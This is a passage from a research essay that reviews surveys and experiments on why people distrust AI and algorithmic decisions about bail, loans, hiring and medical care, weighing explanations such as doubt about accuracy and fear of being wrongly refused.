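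One question in the 2024 survey came close to asking whether people would reject a machine that does better than a human. The Ada Lovelace Institute told respondents that many AI systems aim to make decisions faster and more accurately than a human could, but that it may not always be possible to explain how they reached a decision. When asked to choose from several statements, 37% of respondents said that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them, and only 8% said that accuracy was more important than an explanation. NatCen reports that 31% preferred humans, which appears to be the 2022 figure.

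The 37% is well below the 63% who were uncomfortable with AI decisions, which suggests that many uneasy people would accept such a decision under some conditions. But the question made respondents choose between accuracy and an explanation. Those who turned down the accurate machine may have objected to the lack of an explanation, and might have been just as unhappy with an official who refused to give reasons.

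## Whether people still prefer a human when the AI performs better

Knowles and colleagues cite the bail experiment by Harrison and colleagues as evidence that people prefer human decisions even when AI outperforms humans, but participants in that experiment never learned whether the judge was better or worse than the models. Later research that tests the claim more directly finds that people slightly favour a human over an equally good algorithm on average, but that this preference can reverse when they make real choices.

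### What the bail experiment asked

Participants played a data scientist choosing a model to help an invented city decide which people charged with non-violent offences to release before trial. Each participant saw two models with opposite flaws. For example, one model might be equally accurate for white and African-American defendants but wrongly jail more of one group, while the other might wrongly jail both equally but be less accurate for one. Harrison and colleagues varied the flaws and which defendants were disadvantaged, dividing participants into twelve groups.

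At the end, participants chose between a judge and whichever of the two models they preferred. Eight of the twelve groups showed a statistically significant preference for the judge, and in those groups between 58.3% and 80.5% of participants probably or definitely preferred one. No group showed a significant preference for a model. About half of the people who thought neither of their models was biased still wanted the judge.

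The questionnaire gives accuracy figures for the models but none for judges. Depending on their group, participants might read that a model was right about 61% of defendants, or that it mistakenly denied bail to 35% of them. Someone who learns that a model gets about four in ten cases wrong can reasonably guess that a judge would do better.

The differences between the groups suggest that many participants reasoned this way. The two groups most favourable to models saw no error rates, only each model's chance of granting bail and whether it used race. The group most favourable to judges, at 80.5%, was one of the two that saw both accuracy and wrongful refusals. The groups were small and differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that doubts about performance explain the preference for judges.

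The reasons participants gave are also hard to separate from performance. Of the explanations for preferring a judge, 76.7% mentioned the ability to decide case by case, 29.1% described judges as more accountable or more ethical, and 27.4% credited them with ethical reasoning that models lack. Deciding case by case could matter because it treats the defendant as an individual, or because it catches mistakes. One participant hoped a judge would "recognize outliers in their personalities" who were likely to miss their trial, which is a claim about better prediction. In the two groups most favourable to models, 47% of the explanations for choosing a model mentioned that judges are fallible or that models are more objective.

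Participants were also choosing a policy for other people. None of them had to imagine being the defendant, and some may have thought mainly about their own safety. So the experiment supports the claim that people often prefer a judge of unknown accuracy to a visibly flawed model when the defendant is someone else, which is narrower than the claim Knowles and colleagues need.

### When people can compare the records

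A fairer test would give the human's error rates alongside the algorithm's. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, did this with about 9,000 people, sampled to resemble the US population. Each respondent compared ten pairs of decision makers, who were deciding on either pretrial release or bank loans. Some respondents always chose between a human and an algorithm, while others compared two humans or two algorithms.

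People saw three figures for each decision maker. For loans, these were the share of approved applicants who defaulted, the share of white applicants wrongly refused and the share of minority applicants wrongly refused. The researchers set the figures at random, so either the human or the algorithm could have the better record. They could then estimate how much each figure mattered and whether people still favoured one type of decision maker when the figures were the same.

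Performance made a large difference. Each extra percentage point of defaults reduced a lender's chance of being chosen by about 4.3 points. An extra point of wrongful refusals reduced it by 2.6 points if the refusals fell on white applicants and 3.6 if they fell on minority applicants. Bansak and Paulson conclude that defaults mattered most, which is true when the three figures are compared separately. But if wrongful refusals rise by one point for everyone, the two effects add up to 6.2 points, more than the 4.3 for defaults. The same holds for bail, where the figures are 1.4 points for wrongful detention and 1.1 for crime. People judging a system from the outside therefore cared a good deal about the people it wrongly refused or detained.

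When the human and the AI performed equally well, respondents still preferred the human on average, though their preferences varied widely. This is better evidence for the puzzle than the bail experiment, because respondents didn't have to guess how well the human would perform. Some older experiments also suggest a preference for humans, including Longoni and colleagues' work on resistance to medical AI and Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, in which participants avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed people.

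But people who prefer a human when both perform equally well may still choose an algorithm that performs much better. Respondents wanted much the same things from humans and algorithms, so if the algorithm performed better by a large enough margin, many of those who would choose the human in a tie should switch. Some respondents may also have doubted the figures, for instance because they expected an algorithm to do worse in practice than on paper. And like the participants in the bail experiment, they were judging how an institution should treat the public rather than how a bank should treat them personally.

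### How large the preference is on average

Two reviews published in 2025 combine the results of many such experiments. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 people, drawn from two decades of research on how consumers respond to AI. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI (effect size d = −0.21).

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. Suppose people rate a decision maker from one to seven, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A d of −0.21 then means that the AI scores about 0.3 points lower than the human on average. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the human will be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50%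 if people had no preference.

This average gap is small, and it doesn't measure how many people would refuse an AI decision. It could come from mild reluctance in almost everyone or strong objections from a few. It also combines very different situations, and Zehnle and colleagues found more negative responses in areas such as transport and public safety than in business and management. The gap was smaller in more realistic experiments and close to zero in the most recent years.

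That trend can be reconciled with the British surveys, in which trust has not grown along with use. The improvement was clearest in judgements of how well AI performs, and most consumer uses of AI do not involve judging the consumer. Someone can therefore come to think that AI is competent and still not want it to assess her benefit claim.

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants to try to explain why the preference varies. It sorted tasks by whether AI seems more capable than people and whether the task seems to need personal treatment. It found that people preferred AI only when AI seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary. The paper's supplement divides the tasks in several ways, and the table shows the results of splitting them at the middle of each of these two ratings. A positive d means people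 preferred AI.

| How the task seemed | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| AI more capable, little need for personal treatment | 0.20 |
| AI more capable, personal treatment needed | −0.36 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment needed | −0.40 |
| AI less capable, little need for personal treatment | −0.70 |

The second row comes closest to answering this section's question, because people preferred a human even though AI seemed good at the task. The preference remained when the researchers removed outliers (−0.43) and when they kept only the better studies (−0.39). *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), MIT Sloan's announcement of the research, turned this into a finding that people reject AI "even when it's more accurate".

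That goes somewhat further than the method allows. A group of coders rated how capable AI seemed at each task, so the ratings may not match what participants in the original studies believed or how accurate the systems were. A patient who preferred a doctor for a task in the second row may have disagreed with the coders about how capable AI was. Results also vary so much within the categories that, even in the first row, a new study could easily find a preference for humans.

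Besides decisions about people, such as university admissions, hiring and policing, the experiments listed in the supplement cover robot waiters, film recommendations and computer-written news articles. None of the articles is later than 2022, so the review can't show how attitudes changed after ChatGPT. The two reviews differ on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to AI with a physical body, while MIT Sloan reports that people in the studies by Qin and colleagues liked AI better when it had one.

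The person making a decision and the person it concerns can disagree about whether it calls for personal treatment. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of a recruiter who sees ranking CVs as an impersonal task that AI does well, while the applicants see their applications as very personal. Participants who play recruiters in an experiment could therefore approve of a system that applicants would dislike.

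The best-known evidence in favour of algorithms comes from *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg and colleagues, 2019), which found conditions in which people prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. The people it studied received advice and could decide how far to follow it. The findings show that there is no general dislike of algorithms, but someone who gladly takes a computer's advice might still object to its decision about her. Expertise also seems to matter. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), an experimental paper on dishonesty, notes in its review of earlier work that experts in a field are often more averse to algorithms than other people are.

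### Doctors and tired doctors

People can easily picture themselves as the subject of a medical decision. In March 2026, King's College London and the polling company Focaldata asked 2,093 UK adults whom they would trust more "to get the right outcome" in four medical tasks. Half compared an AI system with a doctor, and the other half compared it with a doctor "at the end of a long and busy shift".

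| Task | Trust the doctor more | Trust the tired doctor more | Trust AI more than the doctor | Trust AI more than the tired doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological therapy | 78% | 55% | 5% | 12% |
| Deciding who is treated first in A&E | 65% | 50% | 10% | 16% |
| Predicting which patients are most at risk of a stroke | 58% | 45% | 13% | 18% |
| Detecting skin cancer from photographs | 51% | 40% | 17% | 24% |

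People take performance into account, since a few words about tiredness reduced trust in the doctor by at least eleven points in every task. But trust in AI rose much less than trust in the doctor fell. For stroke risk, trust in the doctor fell by thirteen points, while the share who trusted AI more rose by only five. Other respondents switched to trusting both equally or gave no preference.

The question was about who would get the right outcome, so these answers are mostly beliefs about performance. A person who trusts the doctor more on this question believes the doctor is more accurate, so she is not preferring a decision maker she considers worse. She may be mistaken, but better evidence could in principle change her mind.

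Another question in the survey asked what should happen if an NHS-approved AI system disagreed with the respondent's own doctor about a diagnosis. Only 7% wanted the AI's advice to be followed, provided that evidence showed it was better than doctors at diagnosing such cases. Most (55%) wanted a second doctor to review the diagnosis, 26% wanted their own doctor to have the final say, and 9% wanted to decide for themselves.

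The 7% figure doesn't show that people overwhelmingly reject a superior machine, because respondents could choose only one answer, and asking for a second opinion is a sensible response to any disagreement. A second doctor might well side with the AI. The 26% who would leave the matter to their own doctor are more likely to prefer a human regardless of the evidence, but they weren't told that the AI was more accurate, since that condition appeared only in the answer they turned down.

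King's College London also asked when people would be comfortable with AI making decisions about their care without a health professional reviewing them. Respondents could choose several answers: 23% would be comfortable once AI had been proved more accurate than professionals, 27% would be comfortable for minor or non-urgent conditions, and 36% said a professional would always have to review the decision. Similarly, 37% told the Ada Lovelace Institute that humans should always make decisions and be able to explain them. The questions differ, but both results suggest that a large minority of the public insists on a human in all circumstances.

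People aged 18 to 24 were the most opposed to AI helping with clinical decisions, at 49%, but only 21% of them insisted that a professional must always review what AI decides, compared with 47% of those aged 65 and over. Opposing a technology in general and always insisting on human review seem to be different attitudes, so whether younger or older people appear more wary of AI could depend on which attitude a survey measures.

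### Choices with something at stake

Participants in most of these studies lost nothing by picking the human. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied people applying for real jobs through PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. From March to June 2025, the company randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent that announced it was an AI, or a choice between the two. A human recruiter then reviewed every interview and decided whether to offer the job.

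Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. The share was 82% among remote applicants and 69% among those who came to a recruitment site in person. Even among people who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65% chose it, although this figure comes from a survey that only 14% of those invited completed.

Applicants also did better with the AI interviews. Of those assigned to the AI, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human, and more of them were still in the job a month after starting. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), a later version of the paper, added that the people hired were no less productive. Applicants could not have known any of this when they chose, and 61% of the company's own recruiters predicted that the AI would conduct worse interviews. Most people in this case therefore chose the AI without any evidence that it would do better,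 which is almost the reverse of preferring a human when the AI is known to perform better.

The 78% may reflect things other than trust in AI decisions. The AI was available at any time, including straight after the invitation, while a human interview had to wait for a recruiter. Applicants who did not respond to the offer of a choice got a call from the AI agent, which explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted. Most importantly, the AI only asked the questions, and some applicants may have been happy to talk to it because they knew a person would make the decision.

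Applicants who chose the AI also scored lower on the company's tests of language and analytical skill. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, which covers further research on the same experiment, says that applicants choose the interviewer they expect to look stronger with. A weak candidate might therefore choose the AI because she hopes it will miss her weaknesses, rather than because she trusts it to judge her correctly.

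About 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to a machine. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cautions that the experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post with PSG after the study ended.

People seem more reluctant when AI has a larger role. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a Stanford working paper, reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers. Participation was about a quarter lower among jobseekers told that AI would match them with employers than among those told a human would do it or given no information. Distrust is one possible reason. Another, also consistent with the results, is that some jobseekers stayed away because they expected AI to bring in more competitors and thought their chances were worse.

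Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, tested the effect of the evaluator separately from most other features of a job. In their online experiment, participants wrote a job application and then chose between submitting it to compete for a high payment and taking a safe alternative. Compared with evaluation by humans alone, evaluation by ChatGPT alone reduced applications by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 points among men. Evaluation involving both humans and ChatGPT also deterred some people.

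These effects are modest, but the people affected had much to gain. Women who disliked competition received better evaluations from ChatGPT than any other group, yet they applied least often. They underestimated how well they would do, so their avoidance of the AI seems to reflect a mistaken forecast more than a settled preference for human judgement.

However, AI can attract applicants when they think a human would be less fair. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite a field study by Avery and colleagues in which the prospect of assessment by AI more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants for technology jobs, largely because women expected AI to be less prejudiced than a human. They also cite work by Dargnies and colleagues, who found that people chose an algorithm more often when they knew it ignored gender.

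In an online experiment reported in *Ruled by Robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), most participants preferred to have an algorithm rather than a human redistribute their earnings. Unlike lending or bail decisions, redistribution does not require predicting whether anyone will behave well, so there is less room for the algorithm to mark someone as untrustworthy.

Bansak and Paulson recall that in 2020 California voters rejected a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, after a campaign costing roughly $10 million portrayed the assessments as biased against minorities and the poor. The vote shows that distrust of algorithms can have political consequences, but the alternative was cash bail, and voters had no comparison of how accurately judges and algorithms predict.

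### Where AI does outperform people

The puzzle also depends on AI being better than the people it would replace. The evidence for this is now strong in diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and general doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that the system was right in 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for doctors who could consult reference materials. In more typical emergency cases, the system was right in 80% and the doctors in 47%. People who told King's College London in spring 2026 that they would trust a doctor more to get the right outcome may be underestimating AI, at least for diagnosis.

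Success in diagnosis does not carry over directly to predicting how a person will behave. A patient already has the disease when the doctor examines her, and further tests can reveal it, but whether a loan applicant will repay is not yet settled. It may depend on whether she loses her job next year, which neither a bank manager nor a computer can find out by asking more questions. The 61% accuracy figure in the bail experiment, which came from data on COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, illustrates how hard such predictions can be.

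It is also harder to establish whether the human or the AI predicts better, because banks and courts never see how the people they turned down would have behaved. If an algorithm would have approved someone whom the bank manager refused, nobody can check which decision was right. Knowles and colleagues mention this difficulty, which computer scientists call the selective labels problem.

There is some evidence that simple statistical tools improve on human judgement. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman and colleagues in which hiring managers who overruled automated recommendations tended to recruit less productive workers. In criminal justice, however, Bansak and Paulson describe the research on whether algorithms decide effectively and fairly as mixed. The claim that AI increasingly outperforms human decision makers is therefore much better supported for reading scans and diagnosing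 illness than for deciding who should get bail, a job or a loan.

Better performance can also mean different things to the person making a decision and the person it affects. A patient and her doctor both want the correct diagnosis, but a bank may call a new system better because it reduces defaults, even if it refuses more people who would have repaid. An applicant who hears that the system outperforms the bank's staff still does not know whether it is more likely to judge her correctly, so she could prefer the staff without preferring worse decisions.

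## The view that people doubt the technology

According to the first of the three explanations, most of the distrust arises because people expect a computer to misjudge them. That expectation gives them a reason to ask for a human instead.

Doubts about the technology explain much of the distrust. In the 2026 survey by King's College London, people trusted AI more to spot skin cancer in photographs than to provide therapy, and they have better reason to expect it to do well with photographs. People in Britain have also seen computer systems go wrong, from the exam grades of 2020 to everyday IT failures. Even someone who doesn't fear or dislike technology could conclude from this that the next system will make mistakes too.

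If the view is right, good evidence of a system's performance should reduce distrust, and people should be about equally willing to accept decisions from a human and a machine that they think are equally accurate. Adding a human to the process should reduce distrust only if it prevents mistakes.

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, adapts an economic model of gender discrimination to separate doubt from plain dislike. In the model, a person judges a piece of work after learning who or what produced it and seeing some evidence of its quality. The quality she expects is a weighted average:

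expected quality = *w* × evidence + (1 − *w*) × prior belief about the source

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1, and rises as the evidence becomes more precise. Suppose she starts out expecting 70 out of 100 from humans and 50 from algorithms, and then sees evidence pointing to 80 for one human and one algorithm. If *w* is 0.5, she expects 75 from the human and 65 from the algorithm. If *w* is 0.9, she expects 79 and 77, a gap of only two points. But if she takes ten points off anything algorithms produce because she dislikes them, that penalty remains however good the evidence is. Aversion is therefore doubt only to the extent that it fades as the evidence improves.

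Antoniou's own experiment could not show which of the two is more common, because it found no aversion to chatbots. Participants marked answers to economic questions as correct or incorrect, and did not systematically favour those from human economists over those from chatbots.

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that errors drive people away from algorithms. It reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer at a business school. They read facts about real former applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model also predicted these rankings from the same data. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's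 for ten students. They earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

Before choosing, a quarter of the participants saw how well the model did on fifteen other students. Another quarter made their own predictions for fifteen students and saw how well they did. A third group saw both sets of results, and the rest saw neither.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although its predictions would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. The same thing happened when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which humans made nearly twice as much error as the model. It also happened when the alternative to the model was another participant's predictions.

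Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results had seen the model do better than the human. As a group, those who saw both were still among the least likely to choose the model. Even among only those who had seen the model do better, the drop in choosing it was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that could test for it.

In the first experiment, participants who had seen no results had more confidence in the model (3.04 out of 5) than in themselves (2.70), so they did not start out disliking algorithms. Confidence in the model was about 2.5 among those who had watched only the model, while watching their own mistakes made no clear difference to people's confidence in themselves. The distrust therefore seems to have come from seeing the model's errors, which fits the view that people doubt the technology.

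But the model was not very good in absolute terms. It earned $1.78 from ten predictions, so it came close enough less than a fifth of the time. Participants rejected a tool that beat them but usually missed, which is weak evidence of how they would react to a system that is right 99 times in 100. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people would presumably choose a model if its advantage over humans were large enough.

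### Why a machine's mistake costs more

People doubt the technology partly because they expect too much of machines. In the largest experiment, participants who had seen no results guessed that the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got about 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves and got about 2. They overestimated both, but the model by more. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* cites other research in which people expected algorithms to be nearly perfect, quickly lost trust in them after an error of any severity, and more readily excused the same error in a person.

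Participants in four of the experiments also thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. *Artificial fairness?* (Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues, 2021) cites a review that lists, among the causes of algorithm aversion, the belief that a machine's errors are built in and cannot be fixed. This belief has some basis, because a fixed formula that misjudges one self-employed applicant will probably misjudge the next for the same reason, while a loan officer who did so may have made a one-off mistake. The reasoning fails if the developers correct the formula, or if the loan officer never finds out that she was wrong.

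Dietvorst and colleagues also tested whether people choose the human because they want a perfect answer and think the human is more likely to give one. Every group instead thought the model was more likely to be exactly right. Many people who thought this still bet on themselves. In the largest experiment, 37% of those who had not seen the model at work did so, compared with 45% of those who had.

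This is hard to explain if distrust is only doubt about the technology. Some of these people may have feared that when the model did miss, it would make larger mistakes and cost them money. But seeing the model perform also made people less likely to choose it, by more than their loss of confidence could explain, and most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

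A smaller result suggests that it matters whether the predictions are about people. Participants thought humans were better than the model at treating each case individually when the cases were students, but not when they were American states. The participants were in the position of the admissions office, and the students had no say, so the experiments better explain why an official might abandon a good system than why an applicant would object to one.

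### Tasks that seem to call for intuition

People can doubt a machine without having seen it fail, because they already have ideas about what machines can do. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments on how these ideas affect trust. People considered algorithms better than human experts at objective tasks, such as analysing data or giving directions, but worse than humans at subjective tasks, such as recommending a romantic partner or hiring an employee.

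In one experiment, researchers placed online advertisements for advice from a human or an algorithm. About 2.1% of people clicked on the ads for dating advice from a human, compared with 0.5% for an algorithm. For financial advice, the figures were nearly equal, at 1.8% and 1.6%.

Castelo and colleagues explain the difference by a belief that machines lack intuition and emotion, and so will do worse at tasks that need them. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. Participants predicted the value of a stock index with help from an algorithm, after reading that share prices depend either on numerical indicators or on feelings and intuition. Those who read about feelings relied on the algorithm about half as much as the others (0.22 compared with 0.41 on the researchers' measure). The gap nearly disappeared (0.36 compared with 0.40) when participants also read that algorithms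 can create art and understand emotions.

Changing beliefs about the task also increased interest in algorithmic advice. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, a summary of the same research, describes a Facebook advertisement for algorithmic dating advice that claimed studies had shown that objective data is the best way to choose a partner. The advertisement attracted more clicks than a neutral version.

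Evidence that the algorithm performs better was less persuasive for subjective tasks, where it was most needed, because participants were less willing to believe it. This supports the view that people doubt the technology, since it explains how someone can hear that a system is more accurate and still reject it out of doubt. Many people see hiring as a subjective task, so publishing an accuracy figure may reassure job applicants less than an employer hopes.

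*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* also cites Castelo and colleagues for the finding that people's willingness to use an algorithm depends more on how well they think it works than on how uneasy it makes them. But most of the evidence concerns advice, which people are free to ignore.

### Accuracy, cost and human involvement

*Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that compared accuracy directly with human involvement. The researchers asked 2,143 UK residents to choose between pairs of systems for processing permits. Everyone considered work visas. Half then considered parking permits that the council gives out by location, with little discretion, and the other half considered permits that depend on need and caring responsibilities, where officials have a lot of discretion.

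The researchers varied each feature of the systems at random to estimate how much it changed the chance that people would choose a system. The table gives these changes in percentage points.

| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost per application rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
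| Applicants lose the right to appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Human share of the decision rises from none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |

The last figure in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. In that scenario, people liked a 25% human share best, perhaps because they worried about how officials would use so much discretion. The University of Exeter announced the research under the title *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*. Human input did have that effect, but accuracy and cost mattered much more.

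This is some of the best support for the view. If people mainly wanted a human to decide, the bottom row would contain the largest numbers, but it does not. The accuracy figures also had a large effect even though respondents had only the researchers' word for them, so people do not simply dismiss such figures.

Still, the size of each effect depends on the range the researchers chose. Going from 80% to 99% accuracy eliminates 19 of every 20 mistakes. The human share of the decision varied less than it appears to. No option left the decision entirely to a person. Even the most automated option, in which the algorithm made the whole decision, said that "an administrator processes the application", so some respondents may have felt that every system involved a human. The visa decisions also concerned other people, as few UK residents will ever need a British work visa. Parking permits are more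 likely to affect respondents themselves, but a wrongful refusal does far less harm than losing a benefit or a university place.

### When a police algorithm gets it right

Good results should make people more willing to accept a system, and some evidence from policing supports this. In November 2020, Hobson and colleagues gave 642 UK residents one of two stories. In one, a sergeant decided whether to stop and search some suspicious men, and in the other, an inspector decided whether to send more officers to a high-crime area. The officer relied either on experience or on an algorithm, and the decision either worked or failed.

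The paper's abstract says that people saw decisions as less fair when an algorithm made them, but the detailed results show no significant difference in fairness when averaged over both stories. People thought the algorithm less fair than the inspector at allocating officers, but slightly fairer than the sergeant at deciding on a search. Overall, people trusted the decision less when an algorithm made it, but this difference came entirely from the story about allocating officers. Hobson and colleagues suggest that the British public knows about bias in stop and search, which may make a machine seem more attractive there.

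Participants who read about an algorithm succeeding were more supportive of police algorithms in general than those who read about one failing, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Whether an officer who used only experience succeeded or failed made no such difference. The test comparing these two patterns narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053), so the result is only suggestive.

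The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that people always lose more trust in a machine than in a person after a mistake. Failure reduced trust in the decision by about as much whether or not the officer had used an algorithm, while the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues would suggest a larger drop with an algorithm. Perhaps one failure is too few to reveal a difference, or perhaps participants blamed the officer, who made the final decision in every version.

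In the search story, "success" meant finding items that someone could use to commit a crime. In a failed search, the police stopped a man and found nothing on him. He and the police would both call that a mistake, but only he was searched. The participants were neither the man nor the police, so they had no particular reason to judge the algorithm from his side.

### Whether knowledge and familiarity help

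If people distrust AI because they underestimate it, those who know it better should trust it more. Horvath and colleagues gave their respondents a short quiz on what counts as AI, which asked, for example, whether a music recommendation system or a spreadsheet was AI. High scorers wanted about as much human involvement as low scorers, so recognising AI does not seem to be enough to make people trust it more. But someone can recognise AI without knowing how often it is right, and on this view that is the knowledge that should affect trust.

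Comfort with technology made a little more difference. Respondents who preferred to deal with public services through a smartphone app did not mind how much of a visa decision a human made, while those who preferred personal contact wanted more human involvement. The two groups did not differ as clearly over parking permits. Castelo and colleagues likewise found that people rely more on algorithms they already use, such as those that suggest films or give directions. This could be because experience builds trust, or because people who trust algorithms are more likely to use them.

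Information about performance has a clearer effect. Antoniou cites a 2024 experiment by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf in which such information made people more willing to rely on an algorithm, but they still relied on it less than they should have. The increase is what we would expect if people doubt the technology. Their remaining reluctance may have another cause, unless they only partly believed the information.

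*Beyond the machine* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026), based on a survey of 3,235 people in Britain and Japan, suggests that trust in AI depends partly on attitudes that have little to do with AI. In both countries, people who trusted the government, university scientists and other people in general were more likely to trust AI, even after the researchers allowed for demographic differences and other attitudes. People who were optimistic about AI's benefits also trusted it more in both countries, while those who feared AI trusted it less, especially in Britain.

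Distrust of institutions is compatible with the view that people doubt the technology. Hardly anyone can check a benefits system for themselves, so people may judge it by whether they trust the government that runs it and the scientists who vouch for it. But someone who distrusts the government may instead believe that its system works as intended, and that it is meant to refuse people like her.

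Trust in AI has so far not risen with its use. Someone who uses a chatbot every day learns how well it writes emails, but very little about how well a lender's model predicts missed payments.

### More accurate on average, but not for me

The main objection to this view is that people can believe a system is more accurate than a human and still refuse to let it make decisions about them. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that people judged identical assessments differently depending on whether they thought a human or an algorithm had made them. Bansak and Paulson's respondents preferred the human even when the human and the algorithm had the same error rates. If accuracy were all that mattered, neither result should occur.

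Liu and Häubl (2024) found that people with weaker applications were less willing to have an algorithm evaluate them. In one study, participants with strong applications applied to an average of 1.78 universities that used algorithms, compared with 1.28 for those with weak ones. An applicant with poor grades may well avoid an algorithm because she thinks it will judge her accurately. The effect was smaller when the evaluation used qualitative information rather than numbers, which suggests that some weak applicants hoped a human would see something in them that their grades did not show.

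Weaker applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment did the reverse, but the AI there only asked the questions.

Defenders of the view have two replies. The first is that people may not believe the accuracy figures, since a bank that wants to use a system has an interest in praising it. In Antoniou's model, people who doubt the evidence give it little weight, so their earlier beliefs still dominate. The participants who discounted good results on subjective tasks seem to have done this.

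The second reply is that a system's average accuracy may not apply to a particular person. A lender might have 1,000 applicants, of whom 50 have unusual finances. If its system misjudges 20 of those 50 and 30 of the other 950, it is right 95% of the time. If its staff misjudge 10% of each group, they are right 90% of the time. An applicant with unusual finances could accept both figures and still be right to choose the staff, because the system has a 40% chance of misjudging her and the staff have a 10% chance. Her refusal would still be based on doubt about the system's accuracy. Pupils at fast-improving schools had a similar reason to fear Ofqual's algorithm in 2020, however well it did nationally. This reply overlaps with what psychologists call uniqueness neglect, the worry that a machine will fail to account for what is particular to one's own case.

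The second reply is stronger, but it makes the view harder to test, because almost anyone who turns down a more accurate system might believe they are an exception, even though most people cannot be. To rule this out, researchers would have to give participants the error rates for people like themselves, check that participants believed those rates, and then see whether they still wanted a human to decide.

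Even then, a single accuracy figure would not show which kinds of mistakes are made. Suppose a system is right about 99% of loan applicants and all its mistakes are wrongful refusals, while a lenient official is right about 95% and all her mistakes are wrongful grants. An applicant who knows that she would repay has no reason to doubt either figure, but she is still safer with the official.

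## The view that people fear being miscategorised

Knowles and colleagues argue that people distrust AI because they fear it will wrongly refuse them. They say organisations set their AI systems to avoid wrongful grants, which leads the systems to refuse many people who deserve approval.

The four researchers presented this in 2022 as an exploratory theory of one possible reason for the distrust, and did not test it with a survey or an experiment. The 2022 paper is mostly about fear, while *Humble AI*, their 2023 version, gives slightly more weight to people's experiences of wrongful refusal. Fear is the better candidate for explaining opinion polls, because it could be widespread even if few people have had a refusal that they could trace to a computer.

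### Why a refusal can feel like an accusation

Organisations use AI to label people as creditworthy, honest, productive or eligible for bail. Knowles and colleagues treat these labels as judgements about whether to trust someone. A score only forecasts what a person will do, while judging whether she is trustworthy also means considering her reasons and circumstances. But an applicant who learns that she is "too risky" may well take this as a comment on her character.

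One of the four, the philosopher Jason D'Cruz, had already written about the harm of misplaced distrust between people. In *Reasons to Renounce Distrust* (2017), he describes a black doctor who offered to help an unconscious man on a flight from Detroit to Minneapolis. A flight attendant did not believe she was a doctor and told her to put her hand down, which delayed the man's treatment and insulted the doctor. D'Cruz argues that philosophers have concentrated on the danger of trusting the wrong person and have paid too little attention to this kind of harm.

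D'Cruz explains in *Trust and Distrust*, a 2020 handbook chapter, that distrust can also be self-fulfilling. People who are wrongly distrusted have fewer chances to show that they can act well, and less reason to do so, because nobody seems to notice. Trying to prove one's honesty may also backfire. A shopper who conspicuously zips up her bag at the door can look as if she is putting on an act.

His remedy, which Knowles and colleagues adopt, is *humble trust*. Those who judge others should doubt their own feelings of trust and distrust, be curious about who might respond well to trust, and commit to avoiding undeserved distrust. They can still refuse people, but they should care about the harm they do when they wrongly refuse someone.

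However, a refusal is not always an accusation. D'Cruz himself distinguishes distrusting someone from merely not relying on her. If you don't notice that a colleague is always sociable, and so never count on her to be, you have not insulted her and do not owe her an apology. Similarly, a bank might refuse a loan because the applicant earns too little, without suggesting that she would break her word.

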